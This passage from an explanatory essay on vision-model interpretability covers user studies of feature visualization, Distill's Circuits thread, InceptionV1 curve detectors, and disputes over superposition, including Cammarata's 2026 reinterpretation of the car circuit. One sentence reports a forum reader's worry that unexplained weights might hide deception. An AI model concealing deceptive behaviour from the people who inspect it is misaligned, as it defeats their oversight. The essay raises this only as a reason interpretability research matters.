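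Reviewers and audience members suggested that the group test the claim about causes more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of it, each partly covered by a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one version and least in the other. Anyone who understood what caused the response should have been able to tell which version activated the channel more.

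The team recruited 323 people online and collected more than 12,000 answers. Participants who had seen visualizations chose correctly about 67% of the time, and those who had seen photographs did equally well. Participants without reference images were correct 60% of the time. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. The study therefore found no sign that visualizations were especially good at revealing causes, but it wasn't a sensitive test, since no type of image helped much. A square 90 pixels wide is also too large to separate an eye from the face around it, which is the kind of distinction the 2017 article discussed.

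In the group's largest study, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) extended the original matching task to nine vision models and 767 units, chosen at random within the layers studied. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants did better with photographs than with visualizations in every model where both were tested. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, so the network used in most of the early case studies was, if anything, a favourable subject.

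For two of the models, they also made the questions slightly harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell almost to chance with visualizations and dropped sharply with photographs too. This is a more serious problem for the early galleries than the ten-point gap between visualizations and photographs, because it suggests that people mostly learned about a neuron's extreme responses from both kinds of picture, and little about its behaviour the rest of the time. The studies of the curve detector and the Trump neuron avoided this weakness by sorting images from across the activation range.

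Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units they counted in InceptionV1 would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They considered it impractical to test whole models this way. OpenAI or Google could probably have afforded it for InceptionV1, so cost doesn't fully explain why the early articles lacked such a test.

Another explanation is that the field judged visualizations by how they looked. Researchers had been refining the technique since 2009, and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) describe a process that aimed for the best-looking images and tested their usefulness only years later. This work appeared at conferences as well as in Distill, so the journal didn't start the habit, though it may have encouraged it by displaying good pictures so prominently.

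### How a visualization reaches its neuron

Even if a visualization looks like the right object, the network may process it differently from a photograph of that object. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1. Each neuron there stands for a category, such as a type of animal, so the researchers knew what it was supposed to detect.

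They fed the visualization for each category back into the network, recorded which neurons it activated in every earlier layer, and compared this pattern with the patterns that photographs produced. A score of 1 meant that a visualization resembled photographs of its category as closely as those photographs resembled each other, and 0 meant that it resembled them no more than photographs of unrelated categories did. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

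This is strong evidence that visualizations of categories don't show how the network recognizes real images in those categories. It is weaker evidence about neurons near the input, such as the curve detector 3b:379. Visualizing such a neuron involves only a few layers, and the researchers didn't run this check on neurons of that kind.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone able to modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs. Their mathematical argument is more general. A visualization approximates the input that activates a neuron most. Even someone who knew the exact highest and lowest points couldn't be sure how the neuron would respond to other images, because another function could share both points and behave differently elsewhere. Without further assumptions about the network, there is no guarantee of predicting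 even whether a response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

That result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualizations are useless in practice. Participants in the first experiment got 82% right. The same reasoning also applies to sets of top photographs, since they too show mainly a neuron's extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means. They also advised always combining visualizations with dataset examples, and noted that Olah and his co-authors had recommended this too.

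### Were visualizations only a supplement?

Defenders of the early work can fairly say that the researchers never meant the images to stand alone. *Feature Visualization* repeatedly checked its interpretations against photographs. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares a visualization to a variable name in a computer program, because it is easier to remember than a number but doesn't capture everything the neuron does. When a reader raised this defence in reply to Casper's post, Casper agreed that visualizations could add to dataset examples, and said he had never heard anyone claim they were simply better. He still thought the field should have relied less on intuition and more on testing its methods on tasks.

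The defence largely holds against the 2020 experiment, because a supplement can be worth having even if it is less informative than what it supplements. It is less successful against the later experiments. If visualizations add information about causes, people should do better with both kinds of image than with photographs alone. In Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), people who saw five photographs and four visualizations for each channel did no better than people who saw only photographs. This is only modest evidence that the visualizations add nothing, because no images helped much on that task.

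An average could also hide individual neurons for which a visualization is a useful supplement. For example, visualizations of the curve detector 3b:379 corrected the impression that it detected clocks. But this is one neuron, and none of these studies estimated how often a visualization corrects a misleading set of photographs.

The comparison with variable names is also limited, because a programmer who doubts a name can read the code. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* let readers click on a neuron to see its strongest connections, and suggested this to anyone "concerned about cherry-picking". Someone who saw only a cover image or a company's blog post had no such check at hand, and would probably treat the picture as an explanation.

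*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that earlier methods still produced repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on modern networks. Its alternative adjusts an image until the activations it produces in the network have a similar distribution to those from real photographs. In a user study, people found the results easier to understand than earlier visualizations. The method moves towards the photographic end of the 2017 spectrum, so it risks bringing back accidental correlations, such as the grass behind a bird's beak. To limit this, it gives more weight to activations that matter to the target neuron. The paper mainly compared its images with other synthetic ones, so it remains unclear whether they would beat plain photographs.

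The original method is also still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied it to directions trained to represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". The paper reports that the images were hard to interpret in places, but still showed that one training technique had picked up more of the background, including the water around boats.

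## The Circuits thread and the curve detectors, 2020 to 2021

A feature visualization shows what activates a neuron but not how the network computes the response. In the Circuits thread, which began in Distill in March 2020, researchers looked for that computation in the weights. Their work on ten neurons that detect curves was the most thoroughly tested case study of the early period. They also proposed going through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and published a catalogue of roughly the first tenth of the network.

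### Short papers on small circuits

In 2018, Distill's editors had worried that authors were holding results back for too long. They intended the thread for sharing work sooner, and labelled its contents early-stage exploratory research. It would collect short articles on one narrow subject, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in adjacent fields, and anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel. The editors planned to try two threads before judging the format, which they thought might be terrible.

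They thought the natural unit of publication was a short paper on a single circuit or a small family of features, though they conceded that this was an unusually small topic for machine learning. This choice probably affected what people wrote. If a careful study of ten neurons is a complete contribution, an author has no need to report on the other 10,000. The thread also had room for surveys and published one, but a newcomer looking for something to add would most naturally have picked another circuit.

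Anyone could suggest an article in the Slack channel. People who had already written for the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel, about 20 of them active. Around ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects, and there were multiple unpublished drafts. Yet the finished thread credits only nine authors, including all six who wrote *Zoom In*, its opening essay. Much the same people therefore wrote the articles and decided which ones belonged. This doesn't show that insiders turned outsiders away, since some of the drafts may never have been finished.

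### Where were the critics?

Very little of the promised criticism appeared. The thread's contents page lists nine articles and no separate comments. One article, *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), ends with a comment by Matthew Nolan, a neuroscience professor at the University of Edinburgh, and Ian Hawes, a doctoral student there. They wrote that the work excited them, pointed out major differences between brains and artificial networks, and wondered whether the work could lead to testable predictions about the brain. They didn't question how the researchers had chosen or labelled neurons. Nolan had commented on a draft as a member of the Slack channel, so he wasn't a complete outsider.

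Distill had shown a year earlier that it could organize serious criticism. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments on a much-debated paper about images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, with replies from the paper's authors. Some commenters spent weeks replicating results and running new experiments. Two initial sceptics independently reproduced the central experiment, and one of them, Preetum Nakkiran, also constructed examples that the paper's explanation didn't cover.

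Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized that discussion and were both on the Circuits team, so they knew how much work good criticism took. They had invited commenters individually, and the paper was already famous. Few people outside the team had practice reading weights, and the claim that ten neurons detect curves probably gave rival researchers less to argue about. When Distill went on hiatus in July 2021, the editors said that existing threads could continue and that they might still publish commentary in limited cases, but the Circuits thread had already run its last article.

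Some criticism reached the team privately. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on two weaknesses: they weren't measuring how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus varies, and they were paying too little attention to families of related neurons. Both topics became central to the curve work, but readers couldn't see the exchange that led to this.

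### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* opened the thread with three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

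The authors described the claims as deliberately speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The authors thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might prove wrong, as Schwann's third claim did.

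The essay supports its first claim with three examples: the curve detectors, a neuron that detects dog heads from any angle, and a family called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. Nobody on the team had expected the high-low frequency detectors, so finding them helped to answer the worry that researchers find only the features they already have in mind. The essay supports its second claim with circuits for curves, dog heads and cars, and the car circuit also serves as its evidence for superposition. In the dog circuit, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that suppress each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to either.

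There was much less evidence for universality, and Olah and colleagues called it "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features in several networks. They wrote that better evidence would show that many models form the same features, not just correlated ones, and connect them with the same pattern of weights.

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, came fairly close to that standard for one family of neurons. They found fifteen of these neurons in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 and similar families in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The incoming weights in InceptionV1 and three other networks had the same construction each time, with a high-frequency component on one side and a low-frequency component on the other. But this is a single family near the input, where researchers already had most reason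 to expect agreement. The team had also planned a third article on curve detectors that would compare models, but the thread ended without it.

How much researchers can learn from a case study depends a good deal on universality. If the same circuits recur across networks, a careful account of ten neurons in InceptionV1 helps researchers understand many other networks; otherwise, it mainly describes one image classifier from 2014. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

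### The case for a natural science

*Zoom In* also proposed a standard for judging such work. It argued that interpretability was pre-paradigmatic and so had no agreed way to evaluate results. Researchers trained in deep learning wanted benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both measure whether a method is useful. Olah and his co-authors suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable empirical claims about it.

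They thought circuits suited this approach because circuits are small. It is hard to say anything precise and true about a whole network, but someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. If the circuit is small enough, the prediction can be worked out mathematically. They admitted that this precision limits each statement to a very small part of what the model does.

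They promised to test their account of the dog-head circuit this way in a later article, but the thread never published it. Olah did report one such edit in his talk. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is the right sort of test because it could have failed, though the slides give no error rates.

Testing falsifiable claims about a circuit can expose a misreading of it, but can't show whether the circuit is typical. A researcher can pick the most orderly circuit in the network, make a risky prediction about it and be proved right.

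The essay's historical comparison has a similar limit. Olah and his coauthors wrote that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's result was qualitative and it changed biology, so they saw no reason for interpretability researchers to be ashamed of qualitative work. Olah made the same argument again with Adam Jermyn in 2024. It is a fair reply to people who dismiss anything without a benchmark. But Hooke's drawing only established that cells existed in the material he looked at. More than 170 years passed before Schwann made the general claim that cells are the basic unit of living things. By this analogy, a picture of a curve detector is a good start on the first of the essay's claims, but establishing that claim would take much more evidence.

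Soon after the essay appeared, a reviewer on an AI alignment forum praised its three claims as concrete and testable, something on which people might build a field. The reviewer argued that once researchers had established that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, discovering new ones became a legitimate scientific activity, especially if they were universal. By this reasoning, case studies were legitimate regardless of how common such circuits were, but the reasoning rested partly on universality, the claim with the least evidence.

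One person who replied to the review worried that researchers might become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid something important, such as deception. Another suggested rebuilding the understood 95% separately and measuring how much performance fell. These readers were thinking about the right problem, though the team was still far from explaining 95% of a network's weights.

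The forum thread shows that some readers valued new circuits for their own sake from the start, but a single thread can't show what the whole field came to reward. In 2021, a reviewer in a newsletter for alignment researchers called the main curve article probably their favourite of the series, because it discussed ten neurons for about 7,000 words and stayed interesting throughout.

### Seven arguments about curves

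Each of the seven arguments for the curve detectors in *Zoom In* counts against a different way of being wrong.

| Argument | What the team observed | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to activate the neurons reliably contain curves | The neurons need something that only accompanies curves, such as a clock face |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle | They respond to curves only in artificial images, or often respond strongly to something else |
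| Synthetic examples | They respond to drawn curves on varied backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | They detect lines, corners or a particular texture |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the next one starts | The ten neurons are unrelated |
| Implementation | The weights assemble curves from smaller curves and lines | The response comes from a different computation that happens to coincide with curves |
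| Use | Later neurons for circles and spirals use the detectors as expected | Later layers use the signal for something unrelated to curves |
| Hand-written circuit | Weights that the researchers set themselves give similar responses | The explanation of the weights sounds plausible but wouldn't work |

The three kinds of evidence are convincing together because each has a different weakness. Photographs contain accidental correlations, optimized images show only extremes, and drawings leave out the clutter of real scenes, but all three indicate that the neurons detect curves. Olah and his co-authors still acknowledged that they didn't understand many of the smaller weights, and that the neurons might have some rare second trigger.

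The team presented the seven arguments as a general toolkit but acknowledged that some of the tests take a lot of effort for more abstract features. A short program can draw thousands of curves, while testing a dog-head neuron in the same way requires a 3D model of a dog. The team had picked curve detectors partly because they were easy to test, so the strength of the evidence for them is not representative of features in general.

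### Measuring one detector

*Curve Detectors* divides the general question into four narrower ones: whether curves themselves cause the neurons to respond, whether the neurons respond to many kinds of curves, whether they have any meaningful second function, and whether together they cover every orientation.

The hardest evidence to interpret came from photographs that Nick Cammarata had sorted by hand for neuron 3b:379. He labeled each one as a curve, an imperfect curve, unrelated, or a curve facing the wrong way. At high activations, nearly all the images were curves. But high activations are so rare that the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images he called curves, so 3b:379 barely looks like a curve detector when judged by how often it fires.

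The team argued that strong responses should count for more, because they have more effect on later layers. They therefore multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. If a neuron outputs 1 on 10% of image patches, 50 on another 0.2%, and zero on the rest, its average output is 0.2, and half of that comes from the rare strong responses. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

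The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as something else. The article attributes this to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Tracing which earlier neurons had contributed to a response often revealed a faint curve he had missed, which is some evidence for the labelling mistakes. After hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. The article suggests that in such cases the neuron is "a superhuman curve detector".

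This may well be correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a mismatch between the person's label and the neuron's response now counts as a labelling error. A second person labelling the same photographs would have given a rough error rate. Without that rate, 55% is decent support for the claim that the neuron mainly responds to curves, but weaker support for the claim that it responds to nothing else.

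The best drawn images activated detectors up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. When the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves, the responses grew stronger at each stage, as expected if the detectors respond to curves rather than corners. The researchers found that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and described the detectors as fragile.

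The ten neurons covered the range of orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined the gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to re-express a network's activations as many rarely active features. Some of these features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others detected curves at orientations where no single neuron responded. One double curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a remaining double curve feature, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser.

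The original finding held up well under a later method, and the curve detector family was larger than the neurons alone had suggested. Gorton also keeps the earlier style of evidence, presenting chosen examples and stating a belief that they reflect a general trend, but does not try to defend this systematically.

### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most unusual test. If the researchers understood how InceptionV1 detects curves, they should have been able to build a curve detector without copying its weights. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The first layers detect edges, and later layers join these into short lines, then longer lines and small curves, and finally full curves.

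The team then showed drawn curves to the trained neurons and the hand-written ones, and the two sets responded in approximately the same way over a range of sizes and orientations. This is much harder to achieve than a plausible caption, since the natural circuit has around 50,000 parameters and a wrong account of it would probably have produced neurons that respond to the wrong things. The copy didn't cope with varied colours and textures as the original does, so it supports the team's account of how the network detects shape more than any account of how it handles real photographs.

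The ten detectors use roughly the same design at different rotations, as do many of the neurons that feed into them, so anyone who understands one nearly understands the rest. This symmetry reduced the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. A circuit without it would take far more work per neuron, which is another reason to be careful about generalizing from this one.

### Ten neurons and ten thousand

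Cammarata and his colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week. It took them months, and they concluded that a complete investigation would fill a book. They answered the worry about scale by saying that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance, as they had been for curves, and that only the closer study is slow. *Curve Detectors* also gives an example of a misleading first glance. A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, seemed to be an upward-facing curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans.

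The catalogue of early vision relied largely on brief inspection. It sorts 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a little over a tenth of the network, into families by hand. It grew out of Olah's resolution to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The team wrote whole articles about some of the neurons and spent only a few minutes on many others. They called the families ad hoc and warned that some were categories of convenience. In mixed3b, the last of the five layers, many neurons were too complicated to describe as simple shapes but not yet specific to any object.

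Even a rough catalogue of neurons can support conclusions that no case study can. Voss and colleagues used this one to study how InceptionV1 organizes neurons within a layer. Most of its layers are divided into parallel branches. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. The calculation was possible only because someone had gone through all 480 neurons, including the dull ones. In the next layer, mixed4a, the researchers suspected that one branch specialized in complex shapes and 3D geometry, but they couldn't test this without a full taxonomy of the layer.

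By April 2021, the published catalogue still ended at the same point as a year earlier, leaving about 9,000 neurons uncatalogued. The articles examined later layers only for particular purposes. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a striped pattern in the weights near the end of several networks, and names small scale as one of the major limitations of circuits research. But there was no published survey of the layers where InceptionV1 recognizes objects, which were also the layers that sceptics doubted most.

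The team had looked at more neurons than it published. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that they had systematically analysed thousands of neurons and understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If that 80% refers to the same five layers, roughly 850 of the understood neurons were there, and the other 2,150 or so would be about 24% of the remaining 9,000. The slides don't define "quite well" or say how many later neurons the team had tried and failed to understand, so 24% is only a minimum for the share that is understandable. Still, these figures are more useful than any of the worked examples for judging the claim that the typical neuron makes sense.

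Coverage within each circuit was also incomplete. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explained that they generally examined a neuron's largest weights because the long tail of small ones was impractical to study. They said they didn't know how much the small weights mattered. They were aware that their choice of pictures could mislead, and noted beside one set of smooth, cloud-like weight patterns that it was typical and "not cherry-picked".

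Polysemantic neurons, as well as lack of time, help explain why the catalogue stopped, because they make connections hard to read. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight may stand for 25 different relationships. Gorton describes this as a significant barrier to the original project, and found that some neurons the team couldn't classify help to represent interpretable features. One such neuron in the second layer split into several features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. The later layers were still a research topic as late as 2025, when *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* examined how neurons divide among branches there, a question it describes as left over from the original project.

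## One circuit as the evidence for superposition

Polysemantic neurons made much of InceptionV1 hard to catalogue, and superposition was the leading explanation for them. The main published example of superposition in a real network was one circuit in which InceptionV1 appeared to represent cars using neurons that detected dogs. Nick Cammarata found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. In October 2026 he announced that they had misread it, along with the best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55.

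### Cats, cars and foxes

Neuron 4e:55 is in mixed4e, one of the later layers of InceptionV1. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. By 2020 the list had become cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Olah and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative, that 4e:55 detects some property shared by cats and cars. They wrote that feature visualization showed the neuron responding to a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Synthetic images are limited evidence for that conclusion, because they show only what activates a neuron most. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors with drawn shapes but did not report doing the same for 4e:55.

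Even a neuron that really does respond to unrelated things isn't by itself evidence of superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions, and gives three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the simplest, the network has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose it stores an amount of "dog", a, and an amount of "car", b, in two units that can be negative. It could set the first unit to a + b and the second to a − b. Each unit then responds to both dogs and cars, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and a later layer can recover both exactly by adding or subtracting the units and halving the result.

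So Olah and colleagues needed evidence of how features come to share neurons, and they found it in the car circuit.

### From a car detector to dog neurons

A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that its output spread over several neurons in the next layer that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, rather than going to another car detector as might be expected.

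InceptionV1 already had what the team called a "pure neuron" for cars, and then mixed the car feature with other features. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, that failure could have explained the mixed neurons. Because it had separated them, the team concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and suggested that the mixing frees neurons for more important tasks.

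An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and a dog raises the neuron for its breed to 2. A car raises all four to 1. A later neuron could recover the car like this:

car signal = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

| Picture | Activations of the four neurons | Car signal |
|---|---|---|
| A car | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| One dog | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
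| Two dogs of different breeds | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 (false alarm) |

Four neurons now carry five features, but an error occurs whenever two breeds appear in the same picture. This is called interference, and it is tolerable only if such pictures are rare. Larger layers have more room for this packing. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

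In the example, the car feature is useful only because a later neuron reads the combination. Olah and colleagues argued that later layers could recover the mixed features, but the circuit they presented showed only that the features were spread out.

They also wrote that they had seen "the same abstract patterns over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models. They listed superposition as one of these patterns and gave the car detector as the example, so readers could reasonably conclude that the team had seen superposition many times.

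### Two features in one number

Stronger evidence that networks can pack features this way came from much smaller networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks simple enough to inspect completely. In the basic task, a network compressed a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and Olah was the corresponding author.

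In the smallest case, a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number, h. It can do so by pointing them in opposite directions:

h = x₁ − x₂

reconstructed x₁ = max(0, h)

reconstructed x₂ = max(0, −h)

To simplify, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is present with probability p independently of the other. If only one is present, the network reconstructs both values correctly. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both values, for an average loss of 2p² values per input. A network that used h for x₁ alone would lose x₂ whenever it was present, or p values per input on average. Packing both features into h is therefore better when p is below one half. If each feature is present 1% of the time, packing loses one value per 5,000 inputs, while storing only x₁ loses one per 100.

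The actual experiments used more features and a more complicated measure of error, but they also showed an abrupt switch between storing features in superposition and not doing so, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a phase change. The trained networks arranged their features in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons, tetrahedrons and opposite pairs like the one above. They could also do some kinds of computation on packed features.

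The finding that toy networks pack their features doesn't depend on the car circuit in InceptionV1. But the researchers had designed those features to be sparse, and they cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The car circuit appeared to show a real network packing its features too.

Sparse autoencoders became the usual response to superposition. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had hoped to "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons became pure features. A sparse autoencoder attempts something similar, usually with more features than the layer has neurons and a training penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input. This design makes sense if the layer contains more features than neurons. If it doesn't, researchers may be studying a complicated substitute for features they could have read directly from the layer.

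### Evidence that doesn't need the circuit

The toy models are the clearest independent support for superposition, but the idea is older than the car circuit. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites related work from 2018 in its history of the subject.

The success of sparse autoencoders is a second, less direct kind of support. A commenter in the forum discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argued that it "is telling us something" when imposing sparsity works so well. The commenter would have expected principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, to find the most important features better. But the commenter didn't expect sparse autoencoders to find a network's truly basic features, and acknowledged that their success might reveal more about what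 people find interpretable than about the network.

The curve features that Gorton found in the gaps between InceptionV1's curve neurons are evidence of this second kind. They are a reason to look beyond individual neurons, but a feature can be spread across neurons without the layer holding more features than it has neurons, as in the example with two units.

Researchers have also looked for interference in trained language models. If unrelated features share limited space, some of the connections between them should be accidents that don't help the model, or even harm it. In August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that they had so far lacked a trained transformer (the type of network used for language models) in which they could identify specific interference weights and connect them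 to performance. In the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had seen many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). They had suggested that these were interference, but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer to study such weights. They took superposition as their starting point, so their work shows that Anthropic researchers still relied on the idea, but it doesn't independently test it.

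People relied on the car circuit to show a large image network building a clean detector for something and then spreading it among unrelated neurons. None of the evidence above shows this.

### Cammarata's second look

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the car circuit was the only one of its kind the team showed, and the only one he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right shape. He and Olah had thought the network was hiding the car for later neurons to recover, but he now writes that "nothing reads that combination". If he is right, InceptionV1 has nothing like the later neuron in the invented example, and there is no longer the main reason for calling the circuit superposition.

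Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a news report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes how Cammarata and his colleagues reinterpreted the circuit. They used AI agents to trace gradients through it and to cut connections and observe the effects. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides, as a dog's face or a car seen from the front does. The car signal picks up this pose information and continues to later circuits that classify cars, while other circuits classify dogs.

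On this account, the car information reaches later layers, so the dispute is about how those layers use it. If a later car neuron uses these neurons because facing the camera is relevant to recognizing a car, each neuron is contributing its ordinary meaning. In superposition, the individual neurons would carry little information for the car detector, and only their combined pattern would identify a car. Distinguishing the two requires careful analysis of the weights, and a defender of the 2020 reading could reasonably ask for that analysis for every later neuron that receives the signal.

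In the new account, the neurons looked like dog detectors because of feature visualization. According to 高, the training data contained far more dogs than cars, so optimization that started from noise tended to drift towards dog images and get stuck there.

Cammarata explains 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. His team adjusted feature visualization to follow the way activations rise in real images, and also looked for images that suppress the neuron. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the tapered fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The 2017 description of the neuron slightly supports this reading because it included foxes, which were no longer listed by 2020.

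The claim in 2020 that cats and cars had nothing relevant in common was therefore probably too confident, but the V-shape reading could also be wrong. People who look for something that unites a set of pictures can usually find it, and V shapes are common. If the V-shape reading is right, plain drawings of a V should activate the neuron without any fur or metal, and a flat-fronted van should activate it less than a wedge-shaped sports car. The cat legs also need an explanation. Cammarata's work on curve detectors included this sort of test, and a similar study of 4e:55 would be more convincing than another set of pictures.

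### Growing or packing

Some neurons respond to things that have nothing visible in common. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron in a language model at first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated, but each step between them makes sense. Cammarata traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of the 2021 article on CLIP.

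Under superposition, features share a neuron because they don't interfere with each other, so the grouping reveals little about what the network has learned. Recursive generalization would make the grouping meaningful, and researchers could study neurons without first unfolding them. But recursive generalization is a flexible explanation, because enough small steps can connect almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training therefore provides more useful evidence than a plausible story about the finished network. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

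According to 高, he also tried to force a network into superposition by cutting the 480 neurons of layer 3b in InceptionV1 to ten and retraining the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, these ten should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, he could interpret all of them, and they had broader roles. For instance, one neuron for curves and loops did the work of ten separate curve detectors in the original network.

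This is evidence against the idea that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. However, the toy models suggest that packing also requires the features to be rare, and curves and textures occur in most photographs. A shortage of neurons deeper in the network, where features such as cars are rarer, would be a harder test. A network can also respond to a shortage by dropping features, in which case each remaining neuron would appear to respond to only one feature.

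### Neurons and the residual stream

Some of the best-known objections to the essay were about its larger message. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. In that summary, neither researcher defends the car circuit. Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

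Superposition could exist in one part of a network but not in another. A transformer has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. It also has MLP neurons, the units within layers that correspond most closely to the neurons of InceptionV1. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in these neurons.

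She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. And a Goodfire method that broke a model's MLP layers into working parts found fewer active parts than there were neurons. This last result would be expected if the neurons aren't carrying extra features, though it depends on the method finding all the parts.

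The difference in the need for compression can be very large. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each share a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so there are 112 neurons for every number in the stream. Turner and colleagues agree that the stream is a bottleneck, and argue that even a perfect list of features would have to pass through it in superposition. But they disagree with Linsefors about the neurons, which they describe as polysemantic, and they use other methods to separate the neurons' meanings.

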